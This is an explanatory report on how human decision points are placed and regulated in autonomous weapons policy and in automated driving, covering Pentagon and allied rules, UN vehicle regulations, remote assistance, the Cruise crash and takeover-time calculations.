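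It is uncertain how many weapons already do this. CSIS states that nobody has fielded a drone with complete onboard autonomy and that Russia's V2U comes closest, but later in the same paper it claims that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Narrower functions, such as recognizing targets and helping with navigation, are routine in Ukraine.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Its central requirement is that designs allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This refers to the use of force in general, so a person need not judge each target. A commander has arguably exercised that judgment by studying an area, deciding that only enemy vehicles are likely to be there, and launching a weapon that searches for targets.

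The directive does not require a person to approve every attack. Michael Horowitz, who had written about meaningful human control with Scharre in 2015, ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy when it was revised. He told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks, though it accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a process.

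The process is fairly demanding. Developers have to test a weapon against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. Its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, and must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the weapon performs. CNAS (2023) pointed out that the revision also requires technology that the relevant staff can inspect and explain, partly because deep learning systems are often hard to inspect and explain. Where a weapon uses AI, the Pentagon's general AI principles also apply, and one of them requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. It is not obvious how that would work for a drone with no radio link.

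Senior officials must also review autonomous weapons twice, unless the weapons fall under an exemption. Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for the risk to people and objects that aren't targets. The same officials must approve the weapon again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. For this second review, the developers must have demonstrated what they had only planned at the first, and must show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

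An approved weapon may have to go through both reviews again if its algorithms, intended targets or environment change substantially. When engineers update the software every few weeks, how often this happens depends largely on what counts as a substantial change.

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that protect bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, from sudden or massed attacks
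- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and uncrewed ships
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The two defensive exemptions cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people, so an automatic gun that fires at soldiers climbing a fence would need senior review. A crewed aircraft is presumably materiel, though, so this limit protects its crew less than it protects people on foot.

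A weapon exempt from senior review still has to meet the rules on testing, legal review and human judgment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. The directive does not cover mines at all, although they go off without anyone choosing the victim.

### British and NATO wording

British policy asks for "appropriate human oversight", a phrase from JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, presents it alongside the American wording, which refers to "judgment", as a rule that Australian troops may encounter when they work with allies. "Judgment" suggests that a person weighs the options and decides, while "oversight" fits more easily with a person who watches a machine and can stop it. An earlier British policy, from 2022, used "context-appropriate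 human involvement".

NATO's 2021 principles for the use of AI in defence closely follow the American AI principles. They call for appropriate judgment and care, clear human responsibility, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They cover military AI in general, from logistics to targeting, and don't specify when a person must approve an attack.

The differences are limited, since all three texts rely on the word "appropriate" and The Cove argues that the national policies are based on the same law. The practical problem arises in coalitions, where an American and a British officer on a shared operation could each follow their own country's policy and expect the human decision at different moments.

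### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year after that. The memorandum also called for a classified annex. Its general aim is to speed up military use of AI and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

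The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable but doesn't use the phrase "human judgment". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". A person on the loop meets that definition. Read literally, the definition also covers someone who studies the results of an attack and corrects the software before the next one.

The memorandum also requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or change it significantly without the government's knowledge and approval. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had taken what Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, calls unprecedented coercive actions against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass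 surveillance. Through such safeguards a supplier decides in advance how a weapon may be used, and the government wanted to make that decision itself.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) objected that a quick rewrite could weaken safeguards and lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also made the more unusual point that one bad incident could lead allies to withdraw the bases or overflight permission that American forces depend on. An enemy who knew this might deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. The letter's six questions, due for answers by 26 June, also covered targeting recommendations from decision-support software, which the 2023 directive barely covers.

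Congress was meanwhile working on its own rules. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and add a second standard, "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision meant to keep people in authority over lethal force. According to Liang, the draft would also:

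- require that people can supervise these systems, intervene and take manual control
- require records of the data and logic behind target selection
- turn the existing review process into law
- create a register of failures and near misses
- forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon

Despite its firm language, the Senate draft doesn't require approval before each conventional attack. It requires supervision and a means of intervening, which puts a person on the loop. The draft could still be stricter than the directive for weapons that search without a radio link, since nobody can intervene once the link is gone. Its effect would depend partly on the Pentagon's testing office, which would have to check the weapons while facing a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The Senate committee supports autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to use them as much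 as possible. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang judged in the summer that it was uncertain whether the Senate text would become law.

In April 2026, without an announcement, the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine, the guidance on how commanders choose and approve targets. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relays a Bloomberg report, based on internal documents, that the new version allows AI a larger role in designating targets. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a software company's commentary on the same report, goes further and describes a move from approving each strike to monitoring strikes that AI starts.

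That would be a change from approval to veto, a major change in the person's role. But the Pentagon hasn't released the text, which may describe what commanders are allowed to do under some conditions rather than what they normally do. SoftwareSeni's account is too indirect to determine which.

The 90-day period for revising the directive ended on 3 September 2026. As of early December, the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a revision, so the 2023 text is still the latest public statement of its policy on human judgment. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

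The Pentagon has moved faster on organization. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command should begin operating by October 2027. The memo's milestones concern careers, legal powers and the choice of a commander.

### The case for flexible wording

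A single approval rule would have to cover both intercepting a rocket thirty seconds from a barracks and striking a warehouse that has stood in the same place for years. Any rule strict enough to be useful for the warehouse strike would delay the interception and get people in the barracks killed. Flexible wording lets commanders put the human decision where there is time and information for it, which for missile defence is before the attack begins.

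Jamming is a harder objection to answer. If a person has to approve each attack at the last moment, the weapon needs a link to that person, and an enemy can defeat the weapon by jamming that link. CSIS adds that waiting also has a disadvantage, because Russia learns from each engagement while the United States deliberates.

A late approval isn't necessarily a good one. An operator with a few seconds of broken video may know less than a commander who studied the area for an hour before launch. If a rule requires only a button press, people can comply with it without using any judgment.

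Some supporters of flexibility don't want machines to choose targets yet. Admiral Bradley, who oversees American special operations forces, said AI may one day determine what to hit, but that people must first be confident it will "deliver violence only where we intend", SecurityWeek reported. His condition is about reliability, so a weapon that met it would not also need someone to approve each strike.

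### The case for a fixed approval step

Flexible wording makes it hard to say what would break the rule. If nobody defines "appropriate", the human decision can move from the individual strike to the mission, and then to the choice of settings, without any change to the policy's text. If the rule instead requires a fixed step, such as a person approving the attack, lawyers, legislators and the officers themselves can check whether it was taken.

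In a Georgetown law journal, DiNapoli argues for meaningful human control over the Pentagon's AI, drawing on Ashley Deeks's idea of a "double black box", in which government secrecy hides software that is already hard to understand. The unreleased targeting doctrine is a good example, because outsiders can't judge whether human involvement is appropriate if they don't know how the software ranks targets or what the officer must do under the doctrine.

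Human approval can be mandatory for some tasks and not others. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, at the US National Defense University, published a proposal that gives software more freedom to gather and sort data but requires immediate human evaluation and approval for designating and attacking targets. The strict rule therefore covers the tasks where a mistake can kill someone. The proposal is still open to Johnson's objection, since the way software sorts the data shapes the human's later choice.

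In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but that in close combat on the ground someone has to judge whether a child crouching by a road is hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 and, twenty hours into a firefight, authorized fire on the wrong position, wounding two Rangers. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team had all pointed to that position.

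The story is awkward evidence for that conclusion, because a human did decide, with good information by the standards of war, and was wrong. Ramos grants that software able to flag contradictions might have helped. The episode best supports Ramos's narrower claim that machines should inform the decision and a person should make it and answer for it. One firefight can't show whether people in such conditions judge better than current software.

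Missile defence is the best example in favour of a flexible rule, but it doesn't require the whole rule to be flexible. The directive already describes defensive weapons precisely enough to exempt them from senior review, and a fixed approval rule could use that description. Strikes planned with Maven wouldn't be much of an obstacle to a fixed rule either, since officers are already supposed to approve those targets. For these strikes, a useful rule would need to specify what the officer has to examine before approving.

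The remaining case is attacks by weapons that search an area for a type of target after losing contact with their operators. A fixed rule could allow a homing missile to pursue a target that someone chose before launch, but it would forbid a jammed drone from finding a new target. Armed forces that expect heavy jamming would then lose a weapon they badly want. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that the issue is how fast a country chooses to "run with scissors", or whether it can risk not doing so.

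## Where people decide in automated driving

As cars take over more of the driving, the person who can intervene changes. At Level 2 it is a driver who watches the road, and at Level 3 it is someone who may be watching a film when the car prompts them to take over. At Level 4 it is often an employee in an office, possibly on another continent. If a Level 2 driver and the software both miss a hazard, the car may hit it. At the higher levels, the car should stop by itself if it needs help and nobody responds.

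### Level 2: the driver supervises

The driver decides when to switch on a Level 2 system and supervises it from then on. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a guide to the SAE levels, lists the duties of the driver and the system. The driver must take over the whole driving task immediately whenever necessary, and the system must disengage as soon as the driver asks.

The driver gets no signal that it is time to decide. If the software fails to detect a stopped lorry, it can't warn the driver, who has to notice both the lorry and that the car isn't slowing down. The driver therefore has to be ready to decide throughout the drive, and can miss the moment to intervene by looking away for two seconds.

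Because Level 2 driving depends so much on the driver's attention, the cars also monitor the driver. When the monitor detects signs of inattention, it gives a warning, then a more insistent one. If the driver still doesn't respond, many systems slow the car to a stop.

The older UN rules, in Regulation 79, only require the system to check whether the driver is holding the steering wheel. The Dutch Safety Board found these rules weak at keeping drivers attentive, according to *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group. Newer rules, in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), took effect in September 2024 and add checks for visual distraction. ETSC called the new monitoring a significant improvement, though it thought one element weakened the package. In North America, some carmakers go further and let drivers take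 both hands off the wheel while the monitor checks where they are looking.

Hands and eyes are only indirect evidence of attention. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a message, or look straight at a stopped lorry while thinking about work. The monitor can show that the driver could see the hazard, but not that they have understood it.

ETSC raised a broader objection when the UN endorsed rules for more capable Level 2 systems. In ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, its automation specialist Frank Mütze calls it "a recipe for disaster" to ask drivers to monitor a complex machine for long periods and then intervene in a split second. ETSC also argues that drivers pay less attention as the systems improve. If so, fewer software errors won't necessarily lead to fewer crashes, because drivers may catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

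European governments may vote on 15 December 2026 on whether to approve Tesla's supervised driving system, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Tesla has renamed the system from Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to Tesla Assisted Driving, which better describes a car that needs a driver's constant supervision.

### Level 3: the car requests a driver

A Level 3 drive has a more definite moment of decision:

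1. The person switches the system on in conditions it can handle, such as a motorway traffic jam.
2. The car does all the driving. The person can do something else but has to remain able to take over.
3. The system detects that it is nearing one of its limits, perhaps because the motorway is about to end or a sensor is failing, and issues a takeover request.
4. The system keeps driving while it waits, and checks whether the person is ready.
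5. If the person is ready, they take control. If nobody responds in time, the system brings the car to a stop.

Sometimes the person has to act without a request. Under the SAE definition set out in Hogan Lovells' *The Road to Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), they are also expected to respond to failures in other parts of the vehicle that affect the driving. For example, someone absorbed in a film might feel violent shaking from a damaged wheel before the software identifies a problem.

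The last step goes beyond SAE International's definition of Level 3, under which a system may leave the fallback to the person. Regulators have been less willing to allow this. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reports that China's mandatory standard requires a Level 3 system to manoeuvre the vehicle to a minimal risk condition itself if the person fails to take over. The standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

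Level 3 also changes what happens when the person wants to take over without being asked to. A Level 2 system can hand over control at once because its driver should already know what is happening on the road. A Level 3 user may have spent twenty minutes answering email. If they grab the wheel in alarm, an immediate handover could give control to someone who doesn't know there is a motorcycle alongside. The software therefore has to assess whether the person is fit to take control, a reversal of the usual roles, in which a human checks the machine.

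### The UN rules adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) explains that the forum voted twice on identical requirements because countries belong to two different vehicle agreements. UN Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement, whose members accept each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada and has no such mutual recognition.

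Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at about the end of January 2027. (UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported in June that this would take roughly a month.)

The global technical regulation has no single starting date for carmakers because each country has to put it through its own rulemaking. Twelve parties voted for it and three abstained, according to the session report in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), and it entered the agreement's registry on the day of the vote. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road safety regulator, states that a country may adopt all or part of the text, or explain in writing why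 it cannot.

Both texts distinguish driving features that need a fallback user, a person who must resume driving on request, from features that don't. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, a system with the first kind of feature must verify that the fallback user is ready before it transfers control. If there is no fallback user, or the user doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a safe and controlled state.

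Working papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs show that the adopted test of readiness involves touching the steering wheel and looking at the area relevant to driving, which could include the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display. The system must also give the user enough information to take over. A proposed explanation of this rule suggests continuous signals, such as ambient lighting or a change in the dashboard's colour. Mercedes-Benz and BMW have used turquoise lights on the steering wheels of Level 3 cars.

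When a car leaves the conditions its automated driving feature can handle, it must aim to stop in a safe location and obey the traffic rules while doing so, whether or not the feature has a fallback user. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) corrected a draft explanation that had suggested an easier standard for features without one.

The rules set few fixed pass marks. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely less on strict tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety case and monitoring of cars in use. A carmaker therefore has to argue that its handover works, and an assessor has to decide whether to believe the argument. Draft guidance suggests that test participants should resemble the system's expected users and shouldn't all be engineers. This is sensible because engineers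 know what the alarm means and other users may not.

Some important details of the handover remain unsettled. In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC proposed a set of changes, which GlobalAutoRegs summarizes:

- If the time for a handover runs out and the user isn't suitably engaged, the system must cancel the handover and bring the car to a stop.
- If the user asked for the handover and then didn't take control, the system may simply resume driving.
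- The system must reduce its control gradually as the user takes over, and may increase it again if the car starts to respond unsafely.
- A film or game on the car's own screen must stop when the handover begins.
- If there isn't enough time for a handover, the system must not attempt one and must stop the car itself.

Much of this sounds like it should already be in the rules. The last proposal is particularly useful because it accounts for the fact that a takeover request can come too late to give anyone a real choice. A request that late would set off an alarm and confuse the user while the software still had to handle the emergency. The proposal on films is weaker than it looks because it doesn't cover a film on the user's phone.

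Letting the system increase its control again is harder to judge. It could prevent a crash when a user turns the wheel too sharply, but it could also resist a user who swerves on purpose to avoid an object the sensors have missed. The system would have to distinguish a clumsy movement from a deliberate one in an emergency, when the two may look alike.

### Level 4: the car consults someone elsewhere

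Suppose a driverless taxi comes up behind a delivery van stopped in a narrow street. The software can't determine whether the van is parked or about to move, so the taxi waits and sends camera images and a question to a remote assistant. The assistant sees the driver carrying boxes into a shop and replies that the van is parked. The software then plans a path around the van, checks it with the taxi's sensors, and drives on. If a cyclist has appeared in the gap, the taxi should wait despite the assistant's reply.

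In remote assistance, a person supplies information or advice while the car keeps driving itself. In remote driving, a person somewhere else steers, brakes and accelerates through a data link. Both jobs may involve sitting at a desk and looking at the same camera images. However, the software still has to accept an assistant's mistaken answer before the car acts on it, while a remote driver's steering error may turn the wheels directly.

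If a car loses its connection to a remote assistant, its software is still driving and can wait or pull over, but a car that loses its remote driver may have nobody driving it. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) therefore proposes defining operating conditions for remote driving separately from those of the automated system, and adding a dedicated system that can still stop the car safely when the connection degrades.

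Britain proposed a fuller classification at the UN talks in October. It covers remote assistance, remote driving, remote fleet management and remote termination. In remote fleet management, staff observe the vehicles without driving them. Remote termination disables the automated driving features until someone lifts the order, and it gives one person power over many vehicles at once. This could help if a bad software update reached a whole fleet, but it wouldn't help a particular car choose between two lanes.

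Terms such as "human in the loop" only partly fit remote assistance. A driverless taxi waits for a person's answer, but unlike a weapon that needs approval, it can reject the answer. This protects passengers from a careless assistant if the software can recognize bad advice. But the software often requests help because it can't interpret the scene, so it may have little basis for rejecting the answer.

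Regulators have only begun to address remote assistance. A list of topics for the UN group's next phase includes it among the matters the original rules didn't cover. Britain has suggested possible requirements for what a car should do when it expects remote support and doesn't get it. NHTSA is considering a chapter on remote assistance in its voluntary guidance, but will take comments until at least July 2027. *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes a rule the EU already has. If a manufacturer's safety concept includes a remote operator, the vehicle must provide views that let the operator assess its surroundings and the passenger space.

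A police officer at the roadside may also direct an automated car, for example by ordering it to pull over or avoid a road. The UN rules require automated cars to have strategies for detecting and following such instructions. Draft guidance allows a Level 3 car to do this by handing control to its fallback user. A driverless car could call on remote staff or let the officer drive it.

### Senator Markey's inquiry

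Outsiders know little about how much driverless cars rely on remote staff. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent 14 questions to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from his office, gives their answers.

All seven companies refused to say how often staff intervene. All but Tesla said their staff don't drive the vehicles remotely, and instead give guidance, approvals or clarifications when a vehicle can't proceed or the software is unsure how to. Tesla said its staff can also take control of a car remotely and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

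Waymo was the only company with remote staff overseas. It had told a Senate hearing that some of them work in the Philippines, and its answers to Markey showed that staff abroad make up half of its remote assistance workforce. These overseas staff must hold a local driving licence but don't need an American one. The other companies' remote staff hold American licences, except for a few at Motional who couldn't get one because of a physical disability.

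Markey's office argues that anyone who influences a car on American roads should have passed an American driving test. That seems too strict as a test of skill, because a remote assistant doesn't need to park or change gear. The argument is stronger for knowledge of the law, because traffic rules differ between countries and a remote assistant's wrong information has already contributed to a Waymo car illegally passing a school bus in Austin. Companies could teach and test local traffic law without requiring a licence, but the public would then have to trust each company's own exam.

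In response to the concern about distance, Waymo argued that the quality of the network matters more than how far away the staff are. All seven companies said their software would ignore dangerous instructions. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", even if the remote worker's pictures were out of date. Waymo said its system can reject suggestions. The companies also maintained that their vehicles can perform all driving tasks safely without remote help.

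Markey's office sees the missing figures as a reason to doubt how autonomous the cars are, but frequent requests for help wouldn't prove that the cars are less autonomous. A car that requests help every ten miles may be more cautious than one that does so every thousand, and Level 4 allows a car to get advice as long as its safety doesn't depend on the advice. A single average would also mix trivial questions about parked vans with questions about whether a person is lying in the road.

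The refusals still matter, because a regulator can't judge whether there are enough staff without knowing how many requests the staff receive. Useful figures would include how often advice changes what a car does, how often that advice is wrong, and how often the software rejects it. Without the last two figures, the companies' main assurance is very hard to check.

### When nobody answers

If a Level 3 user doesn't respond, or a driverless taxi can't reach its remote staff, the car should seek a minimal risk condition. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars would do this, typically by pulling over, if communication failed or became too slow. The system's designers decide in advance that the car will stop if nobody intervenes in time.

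The UN rules use the phrase "mitigated risk condition", and "mitigated" is the more accurate word. A car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway at night is in serious danger, even if continuing at the same speed with failed sensors would be more dangerous. Stopping on the hard shoulder would usually be safer, but getting there requires a lane change, which the fault that forced the car to stop may have made risky. Designers have to decide how far an impaired system should drive to find a safer place to stop.

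How a car should stop may depend on why it is stopping. Britain's October paper lists collisions, faults, remote termination, leaving the permitted conditions and failed handovers as reasons for a stop. A car nearing the end of its motorway section can look for a lay-by, but one that has just hit something may need to stay where it is.

Markey's office points out that relying on a safe stop assumes the car can reach a safe place without the remote help it has lost. This is a fair concern when the car can't interpret what lies between it and the kerb. Even when waiting is safe for each car, many cars stopping at once can disrupt traffic. When a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 put traffic lights out, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation that staff fell behind, and some cars blocked traffic.

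Some unsafe stops could also go unreported under the UN rules. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a working paper on reporting, notes that the text requires a report when a car fails to reach the required state, but not when it reaches that state in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other road users on the way. A crash could trigger a report under other provisions. But a robotaxi that nearly hit a cyclist while pulling over, then stopped safely at the kerb, might count as a success.

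### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked hard but hit her too, then stopped. It started moving again to pull over while she was underneath it, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour before its final stop. She survived with serious injuries.

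No person chose the car's second movement. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which clearing the lane can be reasonable. One of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view, and the software briefly detected them but didn't identify them as part of a person or track them properly.

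California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation later that month. In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software that controls whether a car pulls over or stays put after a collision. The company later admitted giving federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

The car had already stopped, and the pedestrian would have been much better off if it had stayed there. The danger came from its attempt to find a better place to stop. A fallback that includes choices depends on the same sensors and software as ordinary driving, and it may need them just after something has gone wrong.

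Cruise could have put a human decision point between the first stop and the second movement. After any collision that might involve a person, the software would hold the car still until someone had checked the cameras or an emergency worker had arrived. This would sometimes leave a car blocking a lane for a few minutes after a minor bump, but that seems acceptable. A remote assistant would still need to see the right place, which in this crash was the space beside and beneath the car.

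The crash shows that "pull over" and "stop" are separate instructions, and that designers should treat pulling over as a driving manoeuvre that can hurt people. One crash is not enough evidence that automatic stopping is a bad default, since a system that has lost a critical sensor can hardly continue at full speed when nobody is available to drive.

Many weapons have no equivalent of either instruction after release. A shell or an unguided bomb will land whatever its crew learns while it is in the air. A circling drone might be able to fly home when its link fails, if its designers have allowed for that. But a weapon that breaks off its attack, as Directive 3000.09 sometimes requires, is still armed and in the air, and has to go somewhere.

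A weapon usually comes closest to having a safe default before release, because one that needs approval stays on its launcher if nobody approves. This is equivalent to a car staying parked, though it does little to protect a crew under rocket attack.

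## The time a decision needs and the time available

People can use a decision point only if they have time to decide and still change the outcome. That depends on how long they have before it's too late and how much has to happen between the first sign of trouble and an effective response.

### The calculation

A simple model compares two quantities:

- **Time available** = (distance to the event ÷ closing speed) − time the machine takes to detect the problem and alert someone
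- **Time needed** = noticing + understanding + choosing + acting + communication delay

A human decision point works only if the time available is longer than the time needed. The time available depends partly on closing speed, which is how fast the gap between two objects shrinks. The time needed includes the time to act, which covers both the movement of a hand or foot and the delay before the brakes or the interceptor take effect.

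A car travelling at 120 km/h detects a stopped lorry 333 metres ahead, which it will reach in 10 seconds if it doesn't slow down. If the software needs one second to recognize the lorry and sound an alarm, the driver has 9 seconds. Suppose the driver takes one second to notice the alarm, three to understand the scene, one to choose to brake and half a second to press the pedal. Hard braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, then takes 79 metres, which the car would have covered in 2.4 seconds at its original speed. Reacting and braking therefore use 7.9 of the 9 seconds, and the car stops about 37 metres short of the lorry.

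Small changes can use up that margin. If the sensors detect the lorry at 250 metres, the same driver hits it at about 90 km/h. If a wet road limits braking to 4 metres per second squared, even 333 metres is too short. But if the lorry is moving at 80 km/h in the same direction, the gap closes at only 40 km/h and the driver has half a minute.

The curve of the Earth limits how much warning a ship gets of an attack, because its radar can't see a missile flying just above the waves until the missile comes over the horizon. The radar horizon in kilometres is roughly 4.1 times the sum of the square roots of the radar's and the missile's heights in metres. A radar 20 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 27.6 kilometres away. The missile arrives 92 seconds later if it flies at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, or 39 seconds later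 at 700 metres per second.

Suppose the radar and software take 10 seconds to confirm the track, the crew take 15 seconds to check it and decide, and the ship must fire at least 10 seconds before impact. The crew have 57 seconds to spare against the slower missile and 4 seconds against the faster one. If two fast missiles arrive together and the crew consider them one after the other, the second decision comes too late.

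Training the crew to decide in half the time would save about 7 seconds. Putting the radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres would extend the horizon to about 235 kilometres and give more than five minutes' warning of the fast missile, minus a short delay for passing the data to the ship. So where a decision point fails for lack of time, detecting the threat earlier can help far more than deciding faster. If earlier detection isn't possible, the crew have to decide before the attack when the system may fire automatically.

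### How long drivers take

The lorry example assumed three seconds for understanding the scene, and it's hard to replace that assumption with a single good number. A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues covered 129 studies of takeover time, the interval between a car's request and the driver's first deliberate control input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports that the 520 cases in the meta-analysis had an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with means ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car covers 91 metres in the average time and 660 metres in the longest mean time.

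Those figures are means, so some drivers took longer. Takeover times also tend to have a long tail of slow responses, so a car designed around the average would give the slower drivers too little time.

Zhang and colleagues also found that drivers generally took longer to respond, and performed better, when they had more time. The time needed therefore depends partly on the time available, which complicates the calculation. A fast takeover in an experiment may mean that the driver was alert, or only that the experimenters allowed little time.

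Liang and colleagues, traffic researchers at Delft University of Technology, reviewed 100 articles from 2010 to 2025 and found that researchers disagree about when a takeover is complete. Some count it as complete when the driver's hands reach the wheel or the driver presses a button to resume control. Others wait for the first conscious input, usually defined as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

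The difference matters because a driver can grab the wheel by reflex. Two of the studies in the review found that the time drivers took to get physically ready didn't change much between scenarios. If so, that time can't show much about how hard the scene was to understand. The second measure, which the review adopts, is better but still indirect. A driver who brakes hard without checking the mirror has made an input that counts, but doesn't know about the van behind.

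Traffic seems to slow drivers more than some distractions do, possibly because a crowded road gives them more to take in before they can act. In one experiment from the review, younger drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. Talking on the phone in light traffic raised the average only to 2.76. The evidence on age is mixed. That experiment found no significant difference between younger and older drivers, but in another, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61.

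Takeover times recorded on the road are shorter than those in most simulator studies. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, and they warn that simulator results may not carry over to real cars. Part of the difference may be due to the drivers, because manufacturers' test drivers are usually paid to watch the road. The shorter times therefore offer little reassurance about a Level 3 customer who is watching a film.

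### An experiment with seven seconds

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, looked at what drivers do with the time left after they take over. In a simulator, 57 participants played a memory game, tracking the position of a blue box, while the car drove itself at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway. After 30 to 60 seconds, the simulator beeped three times and displayed "Please Take Over!", with a collision blocking the lane seven seconds ahead. The driver had to move into the left lane, pass the obstacle and return.

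Each person did this nine times, with three levels of traffic and three levels of difficulty in the memory game. No one crashed. Heavier traffic made drivers brake harder, steer more sharply, come closer to the obstacle and feel less safe. Harder memory games also brought drivers closer to the obstacle, but had no significant effect on how sharply they braked or steered.

The researchers subtracted each takeover time from the seven-second budget and called the result the takeover buffer. A driver who took over after two seconds had a buffer of five seconds. Drivers did best with buffers of about five or six seconds, with little difference between the two.

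Every driver had the same seven-second budget, so only those who responded within about two seconds had a buffer of five seconds or more. They may have driven better because they had more time, or because they were quicker and more alert to begin with. The results therefore can't show whether a car should give everyone five or six seconds after they take control, or how much a slow driver would gain from a longer budget.

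After each takeover, the drivers also said how much more or less time they would have liked. Most wanted more than seven seconds. From their answers, Liang and colleagues derived a rule for an adaptive budget:

- If the car predicts a takeover time of up to 3 seconds, it adds a buffer of 6.35 seconds.
- If it predicts a longer takeover time, it adds 5.30 seconds.

A driver with a predicted takeover time of 2.72 seconds would therefore get 9.07 seconds. One who needed 6 seconds would get 11.3, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 314 metres. Under this rule, a driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds but a slightly slower one, at 3.1, gets only 8.4, an odd drop that a smooth formula would avoid.

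The adaptive rule's average error in matching the drivers' stated preferences was 13% smaller than that of a fixed seven seconds, a modest gain for a rule derived from those same preferences. No participant experienced an adaptive budget, so the experiment doesn't show that one would make them safer.

Adapting the warning time to the driver still seems right, since any fixed time will be too short for some drivers. Mercedes-Benz gives drivers 10 seconds, which is longer than in the experiment but well short of the longest mean takeover time in the 2019 meta-analysis. Much longer warnings can cause problems, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm or go back to what they were doing. An adaptive system also has to predict how slow a particular driver will be and detect the problem early enough to give the extra seconds.

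### Delay on the way to a remote assistant

When the person is in another building, the car's camera images have to reach them and their answer has to travel back. In its inquiry into driverless cars, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked companies how long these delays were. Waymo reported an average one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those overseas. The table shows how far a car travels at 50 km/h during a one-way delay.

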